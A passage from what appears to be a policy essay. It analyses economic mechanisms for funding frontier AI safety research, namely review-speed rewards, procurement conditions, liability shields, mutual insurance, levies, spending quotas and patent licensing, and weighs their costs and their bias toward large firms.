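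The government could in principle also offer faster clearance as a reward to developers that share their safety tools. If GPT-5.6 would have earned OpenAI an extra $300 million a month, the 12 days between its limited release and its reported clearance cost the company $120 million, close to the price of a drug voucher.

But a developer would have trouble relying on that offer. The order creates no enforceable right against the government, the criteria are secret, and a new president could drop the framework. A developer that did the work first could find that officials no longer wanted to reward it, which is the hold-up problem vaccine makers faced. The FDA's review targets are public and its voucher is written into law, which is why companies will pay $150 million for a voucher.

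Secrecy also makes corruption easier. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers it reasonable to review powerful models before release but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines, with only the test methods kept secret. A payer who offered faster review in return for safety work would need the same rules.

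Governments should also limit what they offer as a reward. A drug voucher brings in more reviewers sooner but doesn't lower the standard of evidence. If the 30 days are there so that testers can find dangers, a voucher that cuts them to 10 gives up safety in one area to gain it in another. The same applies to Amodei's waiting period. A guaranteed start date or a larger review team would be a safer reward.

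The European Commission can offer developers a small incentive. In 2025 it endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. This reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to do much unprofitable research.

Amodei's November plan would go much further by having the government stop any model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. A developer waiting to release a model worth $300 million a month would then pay up to that amount to have good safeguards a month sooner. That would make much neglected work profitable, but mainly work that protects the developer's own model. The law would have to require published research and help for outside evaluators separately. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework that accompanied the June essay, goes part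 of the way by asking governments and industry to ensure that independent evaluators have funding and access to models.

### Conditions in government contracts

Even where AI needs no licence, a government can refuse to buy it unless developers meet certain conditions. Its contracts could require outside testing, access for researchers or publication of safety methods. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" in his April essay, under which developers with a good safety record would get priority in procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data.

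The profit on a government contract limits how much it rewards a company for meeting the conditions attached. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At a 30% margin, a $200 million contract earns $60 million, so a company would drop it if meeting the conditions cost more than that. The full $200 million equals only 1.6% of Anthropic's operating expenses that year.

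A government may also use its buying power for other ends. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models on classified systems. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work soon after the dispute reached its peak. A company that insists on its own safety terms can lose government contracts to a rival that doesn't.

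Arbel also suggests rewards that cost almost nothing, such as a presidential medal for safety research. He cites an American workplace-safety scheme whose members get a flag to fly and have injury rates about half their industry's average. But workplaces must show a good safety record to join, so much of that difference probably existed beforehand.

### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers legal protection in return for meeting a higher standard of care. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, who could choose whether to join and which body to use. Certified developers could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, when a customer misused their models. Ball lists tasks that the system should encourage, including research on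 controlling models, resistance to jailbreaks and information for government testers. He also thinks a certifier could pass safety information between companies that might otherwise worry about breaking antitrust law.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year that a customer uses its model to cause $5 billion of damage, and courts would hold the developer liable half the time. Protection from liability is then worth $50 million a year, and the developer will spend up to that much on safety work to get it. If courts would hold it liable only one time in ten, protection is worth $10 million, so the incentive is weakest where the law is already lenient.

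The $50 million comes from the victims, who lose their claims against the company most able to pay. The public may still benefit overall if certification prevents enough damage. In the example, certification would have to cut the chance of a disaster by more than half to make the victims better off on average, since they would otherwise recover half their losses. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but it would have to notice the laxity first. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, companies would stay liable even if they followed every rule, according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

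### Compulsory insurance

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers in other industries have audited companies, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. He proposes that the United States require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, a specialised insurer that the developers own together.

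The mutual would solve part of the spillover problem. In the five-company example, if research benefits the companies by reducing their claims, a mutual covering all five saves money on every claim and buys 20 units instead of 4. If the law also made the companies pay for all harm to the public, the mutual would buy 100. So insurance can pool the cost of research, but how much research it pays for depends on who can sue and for how much.

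If the mutual covers losses up to $2 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, it bears only 2% of the loss and has little reason to prevent the rest. Insured companies may also become less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*, and critics cite insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers or taught customers merely to meet checklists. Premiums would be hard to set because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper. He expects market forces to limit ordinary product accidents fairly well, so he would require insurance only for catastrophes. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that only it owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

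### Levies and spending quotas

A levy takes money from developers and lets a public body choose which research to fund. If the frontier developers had combined sales of $100 billion, a 0.5% levy would raise $500 million a year, more than Fox's estimate of all current spending on alignment research. But a small levy might add little because of crowding out.

A levy's tax base can shrink, as the Universal Service Fund's did. Telephone companies paid just under 6% of their interstate revenue into the fund in 2000 and about 36% by 2025, largely because customers had moved to services that the levy didn't cover. The base of an AI levy on subscriptions, or on the computing used to train large models, could shrink in the same way if developers changed how they charged or trained.

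A spending quota leaves the money with the company. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*). If half of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing and infrastructure went to research, a third of that research spending would be $1.2 billion, about three times Fox's figure for the whole world.

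This was a request, with no penalty for ignoring it. If it became law, developers would relabel ordinary work as safety research, as they might with a tax credit, and the large sums would give them a stronger incentive than a tax credit does. A quota also sets no standard for quality or publication. A levy avoids the relabelling because the companies don't choose the projects, but many of the best researchers and models are inside the companies that pay it.

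### Patents and the seat belt

A patent licence is permission to use an invention, which is separate from permission to operate. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use the design freely. Arbel presents this as a model for AI, and Volvo estimates that the belt has saved more than a million lives. But free access didn't by itself put the belt in most cars. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars in 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Ford had offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. The high price of a patent licence was probably not what held other carmakers back.

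AI companies mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret. A patent requires the inventor to publish the method, and the inventor can't see whether a rival is copying a training technique inside its own data centre. American courts have also made many software methods hard to patent since a 2014 Supreme Court decision.

Arbel proposes that companies with patents on safety methods should have to license them to everyone at fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory rates. Suppose a method costs $20 million to develop and four rivals each pay a royalty of $3 million a year. The inventor recovers its cost in under two years, and everyone can use the method. But if the inventor could have charged $10 million, or kept the method to itself as a selling point, the rule makes patenting less attractive than secrecy would be, and it can't be applied to a method that nobody outside the company knows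 about.

Existing schemes avoid this problem by attaching the licence to some other requirement. Companies promise fair rates on mobile-phone patents because standards bodies usually ask for the promise before adopting their technology. The American Clean Air Act lets a court order a patent holder to license pollution-control technology on reasonable terms, but only if another company needs it to meet certain legal limits. Courts have rarely if ever used this power. An AI version might set a safety standard in law and then require developers to share the methods needed to meet it. Until such a law exists, a payer who wants a method to spread would probably do better to buy the patent or pay for publication.

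### Licences protect the companies that already have them

Most of these schemes favour large companies. If certification costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales and half of revenue for a start-up with $100 million. A mutual run by five developers could overcharge by a sixth. AT&T's duty to serve rural areas was also its best argument for keeping competitors out, and the public probably paid for that in higher long-distance prices.

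Exempting small companies helps, but Ball warns that a threshold based on today's best models will soon cover much smaller firms. He would regulate companies instead of individual models. A levy in proportion to sales burdens newcomers least.

Carpenter doubts that drug-style approval fits AI. It works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product, knows who makes it and where, and can list most of the things that might go wrong. An AI model changes with frequent updates, and nobody can list its possible harms and how likely each one is. Downloadable models would also limit what a regulator could require for a licence. The best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best closed models, so conditions that delayed American releases by much longer could send some customers to models that no American regulator had approved. Carpenter expects approval to be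 more workable when there are few producers, so a regulator that wanted licensing to work would have a reason to keep the industry small.
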